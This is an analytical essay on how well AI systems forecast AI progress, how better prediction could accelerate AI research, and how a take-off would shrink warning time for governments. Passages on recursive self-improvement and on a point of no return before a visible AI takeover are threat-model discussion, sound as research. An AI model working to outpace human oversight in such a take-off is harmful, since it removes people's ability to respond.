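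The best direct evidence comes from Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, including 1,141 in AI, and tested six language models on advances that came after each model's training cutoff. When a model predicted the date of an advance, it scored:

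score = e^(−0.1 × months of error)

A forecast that gets the date exactly right scores 1. The models averaged 0.481 on AI advances, about the score of a single forecast that is seven months off. They did much worse in medicine, biology, physics and chemistry, where they averaged between 0.20 and 0.29.

Across all fields, the models' dates tended to be too late, by a median of four months for one model and more than two years for another. Even an unbiased forecaster would show some of this error, which resembles the human one, because the test asks for dates only for advances that had happened by March 2026. If a forecaster correctly thinks that each of several breakthroughs could take anywhere from one to five years, the test will include only those that arrive early enough, and the forecaster's dates for them will look too late.

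One question avoids this problem because Wu and colleagues asked it in advance. In April 2026, when the best score on a version of OSWorld was 79.6%, they asked when it would reach 83%. It reached 83% in May, earlier than every model had predicted, though this is only one question.

The models did worst at predicting whether an advance would happen at all. They were right about half the time in every field, while always answering no would have been right 57% of the time. Given the same evidence on 100 AI advances, people got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and the people answered after many of the events had happened. The researchers told them to skip any advance they recognised, but news they only half remembered may still have helped them.

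*How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) covers the easier task of ranking AI systems by their scores on a given test. Language models put 77–80% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse on systems released after their training cutoff, but still better than ranking by release date. Such rankings could help someone choose between existing systems, but these results don't show that a language model can predict when the next improvement will come.

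Forecasts about AI policy are even harder to assess. Scott Alexander got forecasts from two AI systems of the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. These forecasts were unwelcome because Alexander's movement has put its money and energy into getting such a treaty.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives two reasons for keeping his views when AI forecasters disagree. First, people have tested AI forecasters mostly on simple questions about the near future, and much less on long-term, society-wide or very strange events. Second, AI experts, including safety advocates, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. He admits that it looks bad to reject AI forecasters the first time they seriously challenge his views.

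His first reason is fair, because AI forecasters rely heavily on base rates and no past treaty is much like this one. The second is weaker, because the experts' better record is mainly on what AI can do, not on what governments will agree to. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, people who followed AI closely expected three times as much public concern about technology as there turned out to be, so they may also be too hopeful about treaties. Still, the two forecasts are for a very specific kind of treaty, so the chance of any US–China agreement to slow AI must be at least as high.

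### What better AI forecasters could fix

An AI forecaster could easily avoid some of the simple human errors by checking that a revenue figure is up to date and extrapolating test scores on the right scale. If Mowshowitz is right that the signs of a speed-up were public for months, a system that reviewed the evidence every day might also have changed its predicted dates sooner.

Better reasoning can't replace figures that companies keep secret. Costa examined the public data on 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system from 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which is very few for working out how one affects the other. According to 凤凰网, the public version of METR's November report also leaves out the specific evidence that growth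 in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up.

Company leaders can see results like these before anyone else, which may be one reason their forecasts did well. They also have a commercial reason to sound optimistic, and over these 18 months optimistic forecasts happened to be right. An AI forecaster inside a company could use the same private data, but its forecasts wouldn't help the public unless the company shared them.

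Tests also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. With FrontierMath at 94%, even a huge improvement could add at most six points. Forecasters then have to switch to a harder test and work out how the two scales compare, which requires running many systems on both. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in scale between two tests would take roughly 23 to 31 systems, but the comparisons in the audit had only six and seven. AI agents could do much of the work of running old systems on new tests, as long as somebody still has access to the old systems and pays for the computing.

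The shortage of precedents is harder to fix. In a discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, a commenter quotes Alexander's review of earlier AI timeline models by Cotra and Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson predicted spending and the price of computing well, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year makes algorithms about 4 times as efficient, while 200% makes them 243 times as efficient. Cotra's estimate came mainly from one paper about one image-recognition task. An AI forecaster could have searched for more evidence, but it would have had the same short history to learn from.

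AI may also change the trend in its own progress by speeding up research. Suppose a milestone is three years away at the old pace. If AI multiplies the pace by 1.7 and the pace then holds steady, the milestone arrives in 21 months. If the pace instead keeps doubling every year from there, the milestone arrives in 14 months, or in 11 months if the pace doubles every six months. Forecasters can't tell these cases apart from a few months of noisy scores. An AI forecaster with access to a company's research records might distinguish them sooner, by tracking which tasks still slow researchers down and how quickly AI is taking them over.

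## Does better prediction speed up AI research?

AI researchers have more ideas than they can test. Each test takes time on expensive chips, and many promising ideas turn out not to help. If researchers could predict which ideas would work, they could skip many of the failures and make more progress with the same chips.

Suppose a company has 100 ideas, of which 10 would work. Testing them all takes 100 experiments, or 10 per success. Now suppose an AI forecaster screens the ideas first and keeps 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. That leaves 8 good ideas and 27 bad ones, so the company runs 35 experiments and gets 8 successes, or about 4.4 experiments per success. (These numbers are invented.)

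The screen also rejects two of the company's ten good ideas. If the company has no other ideas to test, it runs 65 fewer experiments and gets eight successes instead of ten. But if AI can easily produce more ideas, the company can screen about 286, test the 100 that pass, and get about 23 successes from the same number of experiments that used to produce 10.

Screening helps less when more ideas are good. If half would work, the same screen cuts the number of experiments per success only from 2 to about 1.4. The company also won't notice the good ideas it rejects unless it tests some of the rejects.

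Getting 2.3 times as many successes from each experiment doesn't make research 2.3 times as fast, because people or AI systems still have to think of the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress (better algorithms and training methods) depends on both inputs:

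speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

If better choices make computing power 2.3 times as effective, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.3^0.45, or about 1.45. The exponent is an assumption, but any model in which labour also matters will give a speed-up smaller than 2.3.

### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether AI can do this kind of screening. The AI had to predict which of two competing methods from an AI conference paper, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, scored better on most of the paper's tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of methods, gave it a tool that finds and summarises earlier research, and tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea from after the model's training cutoff.

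Training on past results made a large difference. The trained system picked the better idea 77% of the time. Without the training, GPT-4.1 got 52%, even with the same research tool, and OpenAI's o3 did about as well. Both untrained models still beat random guessing, which would have scored 25% because each model answered every question twice, with the ideas in a different order, and got no credit if its answers disagreed.

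Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 specialists in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs. Five specialists judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the system. With so few pairs, the size of the lead is very uncertain. The best specialist on each topic, picked with hindsight, got 60%. The specialists often wrongly preferred the idea with more complicated mathematics.

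The system was right 63.6% of the time on ideas from 35 unpublished projects, some of which an AI had proposed. This is probably a better guide to how useful it would be inside a company than its accuracy on published papers, which mostly promote methods that worked. Because the projects were unpublished, the model also could not have read the results.

*Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, a 2026 ICLR paper, found much the same with 11,488 pairs of research ideas. Small models trained on past results were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. Training the small models to explain their reasoning lowered their accuracy to 71.35%. In Wen and colleagues' study, training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning removed the benefit altogether. The most accurate systems so far therefore can't offer a researcher much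 explanation of why to accept their choice.

### Choosing one experiment after another

Researchers more often run an experiment, look at the result and decide what to try next than choose between two finished ideas. Research taste is the field's term for skill at choosing, in advance, experiments and ideas that will work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of this skill with eight AI research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and fine-tuning existing models.

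The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI system, the same one for every model tested, writes all the code. This keeps coding skill from being mistaken for good judgment about experiments. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem with the same coding system and the same 40 hours, after paid time to read up on the subject, and the best attempt became the human standard. The main measure is:

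compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs / chip time the model needs to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half the chip time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over people is fairly well established, but the size of that lead is uncertain. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

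The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their results after the full 40 hours, relative to the experts', has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching a good result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly. They gave models a description of an experiment and the scores of earlier ones, then asked them to predict the new score. Across 1,173 experiments, predicting the same score as the previous experiment gave an average error of 0.608, where 1 is the typical change from one experiment to the next. Repeating the same experiment gives slightly different scores, so even a perfect prediction of the average score would leave an error of at least 0.211. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

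The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year, and on that trend models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. This is slow compared with a multiplier that doubles every three months, which suggests that much of the recent gain came from other skills, such as thinking of better things to try. But a small improvement in prediction could still have a large effect by changing which experiments a model runs.

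In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments. It often began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It became about 1.38 times as efficient, but the confidence interval includes no improvement. The model also read more widely, so any gain may not be due to the predictions alone.

The problems in TasteVal are easier to measure than much of the work at a leading AI company. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts knew how their work would be scored.

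The best experts were also more careful not to mistake luck for improvement. They measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Another AI reviewed 540 of the models' final submissions and found no truly new component in any of them. The experts' submissions had none either, so this doesn't show that people were more original, and we can learn little from the test about major new ideas.

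### Judging what is worth doing

A company that chooses experiments efficiently can still waste them on a problem that doesn't matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) examines this broader judgment using proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and models have to say which proposal in each pair a researcher preferred.

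Claude Fable 5 got 60%, slightly better than chance, while other researchers would get an estimated 77%. All the other models were close to chance, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5. Fable 5 did better with more thinking, having got only 48% at its lowest thinking setting, but more thinking didn't reliably help the other models.

This test uses researchers' opinions as the right answers. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with each other's preferences 53% of the time. The 77% applies only to pairs where one researcher felt very confident and saw a large difference in quality. Experienced researchers can also share a mistaken view, and the specialists in the study by Wen and colleagues did no better than chance at predicting results. A model that disagrees with researchers about a proposal may therefore be right.

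Some of the models' faults don't depend on whose opinion is right, though. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Hiding that question improved their accuracy by 17 points, on only 18 pairs.

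The models probably do better on TasteVal because its results are quick and easy to measure. The model gets a score within hours, so it can adjust its approach, and developers can train future models on thousands of these scores. But it may take years to find out whether a safety proposal was worth pursuing, and nobody may ever test the rejected proposals. Developers can instead train a model on experts' preferences, but then it will also learn the experts' mistakes.

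This could make AI speed up some kinds of research much more than others. Researchers trying to raise a model's score on a coding test get clear feedback, but Baig and colleagues point out that many questions in AI safety have no clear measure. A company might then find it much easier to automate work on making AI more capable than work on making it safe.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a better AI forecaster makes the average experiment 10% more productive. Research speeds up, so developers soon build an even better forecaster, which adds another 2%. That 2% leads to a further 0.4%, and so on. Each round returns a fraction g of the one before, in this case 0.2, so:

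total gain = first gain × (1 + g + g² + …) = first gain / (1 − g)

With g at 0.2, the original 10% becomes 12.5%. The table shows some other values. They are all illustrative, because nobody has measured g.

| Fraction returned each round (g) | Total gain as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

If g is exactly 1, each round adds as much as the last, and if g is above 1, each round adds more. In either case, the gains would continue without any further push from outside, though not necessarily quickly. If each round took six months and g was 1.05, the gain per round would take about seven years to double.

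It would be hard for better prediction alone to push g to 1. In Greenblatt's model, making experiments 1% more productive speeds up software progress by about 0.45%. To sustain the loop, that 0.45% speedup would have to improve prediction enough to make experiments another 1% more productive.

The benefit of better prediction is also limited. In the example with 100 ideas, even a perfect screen would only cut the number of experiments per success from 10 to 1. So even if g starts above 1, it has to fall as forecasts get close to that limit, unless researchers move on to harder ideas with a lower success rate.

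However, AI also speeds up research in other ways, such as writing code, and the returns from these add to the return from prediction. If everything except prediction returns 0.6 per round, the total gain is 2.5 times the first round's gain. Adding 0.2 from prediction raises this to 5 times. If everything else returns 0.85, the same 0.2 raises g above 1. A modest improvement in prediction therefore matters much more if the rest of the loop is already close to sustaining itself.

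Jaffe and Sherburn tried to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself, using a model by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues. The model measures progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' scores on many tests. The loop sustains itself only if each extra point increases research effort by about 17%. Cunningham's group had estimated that the AI help researchers report increases it by about 9% per point, not counting better choice of experiments. On TasteVal, each point has recently made experiments about 16% more productive.

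Adding this would make the loop self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham's group considers plausible for the payoff from better researchers, assuming AI does all the research. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only at the higher values, and if experiments also take more than about 30% of the budget, it doesn't sustain itself at any of them.

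Jaffe and Sherburn also put the TasteVal trend into the AI Futures Project's model. This raised the chance from 51% to 88% that improvements in research taste alone would make progress keep accelerating. They call both calculations naive extrapolations. Both assume that a trend from short experiments on one chip will continue and also hold in a large company. The second calculation also assumes that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as at choosing experiments, and the TASTE results give some reason to doubt this.

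### Is AI research already speeding up?

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led several forecasters to bring their timelines forward. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use, and interviewed about 15 of its employees.

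METR estimates that Anthropic's pace since October 2025 has been roughly double that of the previous year and a half. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the increase was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but it was only 1.4-fold when models from all developers were included. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks where AI is best at choosing experiments.

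METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but that figure covers everything AI does for Anthropic's researchers, so it doesn't show how much comes from better prediction. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't use it to estimate that share.

The overall pace of AI progress can't settle the question either. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling that pace would take a much larger increase in labour. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power. If that power keeps growing at its usual rate, software progress has to go two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the required increase in labour is the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra's best guess is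 about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Anthropic's staff report about twelve.

Choosing better experiments would change this calculation. Suppose software progress is 2.5 times as fast. If AI has only added labour, it must have multiplied labour by 6.25 (2.5 squared). If AI has also made each experiment twice as productive, multiplying labour by 3.1 is enough. Both explanations give the same overall pace, and staff who say they get twelve times as much done may not know how much of that comes from choosing better experiments.

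Tadepalli suggests that extra chips for experiments may also explain part of the acceleration, since a company whose researchers work much faster has a strong reason to give them more chips. If Anthropic increased those chips in proportion to its researchers' speed, AI's own share of the speed-up falls below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out an effect from the chips researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli's argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, so figures on how it actually used its chips would be a better test.

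Part of the change may not come from AI helping researchers. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, around the time the company introduced models trained to reason at length. AI coding agents were too weak to have caused that speed-up. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may come from the same improvement in training, made later. This would also help explain why the increase looks smaller when METR includes other developers.

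However, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, but that the unreleased models show a lasting change of pace. One improvement in training would explain a single jump more easily than a lasting change.

METR's other November study, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), used data from OpenAI to examine how well 13 models predict text from OpenAI's own code after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss measures the error in these predictions, so lower is better. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast.

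Pretraining loss measures only how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model can get better at this without getting better at predicting which experiment will work. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of training, when models learn to write code and solve science problems. It is therefore a poor guide to research taste, and it can't be used to tell why the loss fell faster.

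gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a fairly ordinary explanation for the fall. OpenAI may have struggled for two years to train larger models, then fixed the problem and applied two years of mostly human research at once, using computing power it already had. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March as two years of research coming together. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing.

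An AI company could measure how much prediction contributes by running its own experiment. It would give randomly chosen research teams an AI system's ranking of their ideas, while keeping coding tools and the number of chips the same for all teams. It could then isolate the effect of the rankings by comparing successes per hour of chip time between teams with and without them. The company would also have to test some of the lowest-ranked ideas to find out how many good ones it was losing.

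## Does a take-off leave more or less time to act on a forecast?

If AI research speeds up, anything that depends on it arrives sooner, so people have less time to act on a forecast unless they can also see further ahead. The foresight horizon is how far ahead forecasts stay useful, measured in years of progress at the pace before take-off. Warning time is the calendar time between a usable forecast of an event and the event itself. For an event at the edge of the horizon:

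warning time = foresight horizon / speed-up in progress

Suppose forecasters can foresee as much progress as took three years before the take-off. If progress then runs twice as fast, people get 18 months' warning instead of three years. If it runs ten times as fast, they get under four months.

To restore the three years at ten times the pace, forecasters would have to see 30 years of progress ahead, and greater accuracy alone probably won't make that possible. Suppose the error in a forecast doubled with each year of progress, much as errors in a weather forecast double every day or two. Seeing six years of progress ahead instead of three would then require a starting error eight times smaller, and seeing 30 years ahead would require one about 130 million times smaller. Nobody has measured how quickly errors grow in forecasts of AI progress, and broad forecasts probably stay accurate further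 ahead than detailed ones, but extending the horizon tenfold would still be hard.

### How long it takes to respond

METR's study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks. Planning exercises can take longer. CFG, a European think tank, worked on a set of AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and had to revise them along the way to keep up with developments in AI.

Building something usually takes longer still. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the US Department of Energy announced nine supercomputers in late 2025 and expected some to be running as soon as 2026. The table counts this as one year, which is an underestimate because planning starts before the announcement. Laws can take longer than any of these. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force 39 months later.

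| Response | Time taken | Progress meanwhile at twice the old pace | Progress meanwhile at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study | 11 weeks | 5 months | 2.1 years |
| CFG's scenarios | 8 months | 16 months | 6.7 years |
| First new supercomputers | about 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |
| EU AI Act | 39 months | 6.5 years | 32.5 years |

With a three-year horizon, a law like the AI Act takes slightly too long even at the old pace. At twice the pace, there is still time for the other three. At ten times the pace, there is time only for the study, with about a month left to act on its results.

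*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, describes a scenario in which the century from 1925 is compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a much riskier course.

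A take-off speeds up events but mostly not human thought or political timetables, so the paper compares it to everyone being awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If people sped up too, the crisis would just be over sooner. AI can shorten some of the work, for example by drafting a bill overnight, but legislators still have to read it, argue about it and vote.

### What the formula leaves out

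People may not notice that they have been warned. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The review came nearly four months after the July date, and at ten times the old pace a delay that long would use up all the warning time.

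A more useful sum is therefore:

time to spare = warning time − time to notice − time to respond

With 18 months' warning, four months to notice and a year to build something, people have two months to spare.

The formula also assumes that the speed-up stays constant. If progress is already twice as fast and its pace then doubles every six months, three years of progress takes under ten months instead of the 18 the formula gives. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

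A milestone can also move closer even if the speed-up stays the same. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's findings. One is that AI will soon fully automate AI research, which would bring that event closer, perhaps already within the forecasters' horizon. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, which would leave less warning of everything that follows. Davidson thinks the findings strongly support earlier automation but only moderately support continued acceleration.

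The deadline for acting may come before the forecast event. Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment when AI is visibly in charge from an earlier point of no return, after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference. If a forecast gives 18 months' warning of a visible takeover but the point of no return is six months away, people have only six months to act.

### Why foresight might fall behind

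One argument for pessimism is that people can't predict what minds smarter than theirs will do. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) points out that humans solve problems much faster than natural selection does because they can try out ideas in their heads. It argues that machines that did this faster than humans would overtake us in a similar way, then build smarter machines on even shorter timescales. Our existing models of the world would then stop working. Vinge, who also wrote science fiction, reported that writers in the genre already felt "an opaque wall across the future", and he expected the triggering event to surprise perhaps even the researchers involved.

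Vinge also distinguishes minds that only think faster than humans from minds that think better. Faster minds mainly increase the speed-up, so they shorten the warning without making their plans harder to understand. Better minds could shrink the horizon, because people might not understand what they were seeing.

Even then, some forecasts should still be possible. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. Vinge himself said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that forecast could still prove right. But a government can't work out what to prepare for from a rough arrival date alone.

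Forecasters can also fail when no superhuman minds are involved, because they learned from a calmer past. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) examines US inflation in 2021, which averaged 6.93%. Professional forecasters' estimates for the year averaged 3.89%, although they kept updating them as the year went on. By December 2020 they could already see extreme supply-chain problems, rising commodity prices and loose monetary policy. But decades of stable prices dominated the data behind their models, and most forecasters didn't start raising their estimates until the second half of 2021.

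When Stevanović corrected a simple model using its errors from 1978 and 1979, it predicted inflation of 6.83%. People who had lived through that period also did better. In February 2021, Americans over 60 expected inflation of 4% over the next year, while those under 40 expected 3%. The correction benefits from hindsight, though Stevanović argues that the resemblance to the 1970s was visible at the time. A take-off would be harder to forecast because forecasters have no earlier one to learn from.

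AI forecasters may make the opposite mistake and expect rapid growth to continue for too long. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 language models forecast ranges for series that accelerate and may then reverse, such as cases in an epidemic. On historical US measles data, more capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64) but less accurate 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). The more capable models raised the top of their ranges to follow the growth, but most outbreaks turned out much smaller.

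When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the 1980s, it noted that a currency reform might stabilize them but followed the trend anyway, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. AI progress could also accelerate and then stall, for example if chips ran short or governments intervened, so an AI forecaster might raise a false alarm. However, the models in these tests were usually given only numbers and did little reasoning. When Merrill and colleagues told them the country and starting date of a COVID-19 outbreak, the more capable models did better again.

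### Feedback and ageing data

A take-off also gives forecasters fewer chances to learn from their mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a forecast can take months or years to check. Someone who learns from three-month questions gets 12 rounds of feedback during three years of progress at the old pace, but only one if the same progress happens ten times faster.

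Questions about AI itself may resolve sooner during a take-off because the events happen sooner, but the tests that settle them can become too easy. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated from other results that Claude Mythos had a 50% success rate on software tasks that would take a person about 40 hours. The longest task in METR's test was 30 hours, so the test couldn't measure this properly.

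Language models' forecasts may also get worse as their training data ages. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested eight older models, including GPT-4, on questions generated from each day's news. Between January 2020 and December 2024, average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% to 50.7%, about the same as guessing. Giving the models news articles helped, but accuracy still declined.

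That fall exaggerates the loss of forecasting skill. Many of the earlier questions predated the models' cutoff dates, so the models could answer them from memory. The researchers also counted refusals to answer as mistakes.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* provides newer evidence that ageing text is a problem. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained small language models, each on web text from a single year, and tested them on text from other years. The models did worse the further the test year was from their training year, especially when the test year came later.

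Search only partly makes up for this. *LLMLagBench* (2025) warns that a model with a search tool may fail to detect that a question depends on recent events, or may find incomplete results. False memories may be worse than missing ones. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested four recent models without search. Wrong memories of how similar past events turned out were associated with about three times as much extra forecasting error as missing memories. The link may not be causal, since a model with little knowledge of a subject may both misremember it and forecast it badly.

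If the relevant facts changed ten times as fast, a model's knowledge would become as outdated in five weeks as it now does in a year. But much of the world wouldn't change that fast, and developers might release new models more often.

### Why foresight might keep up

AI forecasters can at least keep forecasting from taking up the warning time. At ten times the old pace, people get less than four months of warning, so an eight-month scenario project would take too long, while an AI forecast takes minutes. An AI system could also repeat the forecast every day, which might cut the delay in noticing a change from four months to a few days, provided somebody reads the result and believes it.

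Fresh data also makes forecasts more accurate. Thomas and colleagues found that, on a coding test, a model's latest monthly score predicted its next one with 45% less error than the average of all its past scores. When the score was 12 months old instead of one, the error more than doubled. AI companies have the freshest data on AI progress. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend in a graph Anthropic had published, which showed how far AI had automated the company's research tasks over time. The extended trend gave a date of late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher.

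An AI system that read the results of every experiment inside a company as soon as they came in might give that company months more warning than the public gets. But access to internal results wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version of its study had several plausible interpretations.

Simulations could give forecasters feedback without making them wait for real events. Merrill and colleagues had AI players compete in Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires, and froze each game partway through. Language models then forecast how the game would continue, such as how much money an empire would have many turns later. The researchers could let the game run and score the forecasts immediately. Forecasters could practise on thousands of simulated take-offs in the same way, but this would help only if the simulations resembled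 a real take-off.

The most ambitious hope is that AI systems will understand their successors better than people do, since they might have designed those successors and could read far more of the research than any person. There is a little evidence for this. Small models trained on past results have beaten GPT-5 at picking the better of two AI research ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that these models did at least as well as GPT-5 even on ideas from parts of AI research outside their training and from 2024 or later.

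But choosing between two ideas is much easier than predicting what a new kind of AI system will do. Wu and colleagues found that giving models relevant earlier research improved their forecasts of scientific advances, but the forecasts still fell far short. Simulation and insight into future systems could extend the foresight horizon, but so far there is less evidence for them than for the ways of saving time.

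### Software and the physical world

AI research may speed up long before factories, drugs or weapons do. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) compares views of take-off by their predictions for physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. The measure is how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years or so, these fields will make in each calendar year once AI can do all their scientists' intellectual work.

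In Cotra's fast take-off, AI systems spend months improving themselves until they are vastly superhuman, while physical technology hardly changes. Then, within months or even days, they invent technologies that would have taken people centuries. In a slow take-off, AI can't keep accelerating its own progress until it has also automated the physical work behind it, such as making chips. Change is more gradual, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no take-off, because they think automating research would speed it up only modestly or just prevent it from slowing down.

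The table applies a three-year horizon to each view. The speed-ups are invented to match Cotra's descriptions.

| View | Software speed-up | Warning for software | Physical speed-up | Warning for physical technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No take-off | 1 | 3 years | 1 | 3 years |
| Slow take-off | 4 | 9 months | 3 | 1 year |
| Fast take-off, first months | 20 | 8 weeks | 1 | 3 years |
| Fast take-off, afterwards | 100 | 11 days | 100 | 11 days |

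The three years' warning for physical technology at the start of a fast take-off is misleading. Suppose a new weapon is three years of progress away and the software phase lasts six months. Physical technology makes half a year of progress during the software phase, and the remaining two and a half years of progress then take nine days. People who thought they had three years would have a little over six months.

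Some physical delays would probably remain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that research will speed up most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* similarly distinguishes growth in AI's capabilities from growth in its effects, which depend more on how people deploy it and on other bottlenecks. A government might have years to prepare for a drug that AI has already designed, while it goes through clinical trials, but wouldn't get the same extra time before a cyberattack, which needs no factory or trial.

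A slow take-off would also be easier to see from outside AI companies. Cotra expects its physical signs to appear before AI can do all of a scientist's work, so a government could watch for new factories and robots even if the companies kept their results secret. In a fast take-off, most of the early evidence would be inside the companies.

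## What does better forecasting change in plans for take-off?

A take-off would shorten warning time, so people planning for one have a reason to get good forecasting tools before it starts. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) recommend this, along with AI tools for negotiation, treaty verification and safety research. They think roughly 30% of the people working on threats to humanity's survival should focus on such tools now, and perhaps more than half later.

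### Getting the order right

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could speed up an important tool by decades, because companies usually build valuable tools soon after they become possible. But companies neglect some tools, and a determined group might speed those up by months or even years.

Suppose AI that can design a new kind of weapon is 20 months away, and AI that could warn a government about such a weapon is 22 months away. Bringing the warning AI forward by three months puts it first. Delaying the weapon-designing AI by three months would work too, but every company able to build it would have to agree, while anyone can start work on the warning AI.

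Getting a warning system a month before the weapon may not help much, because the government also needs time to act on the warnings. The lead shrinks as progress speeds up. If the system would arrive six months before the weapon at the ordinary pace of progress, it would arrive only 18 days before it at ten times that pace.

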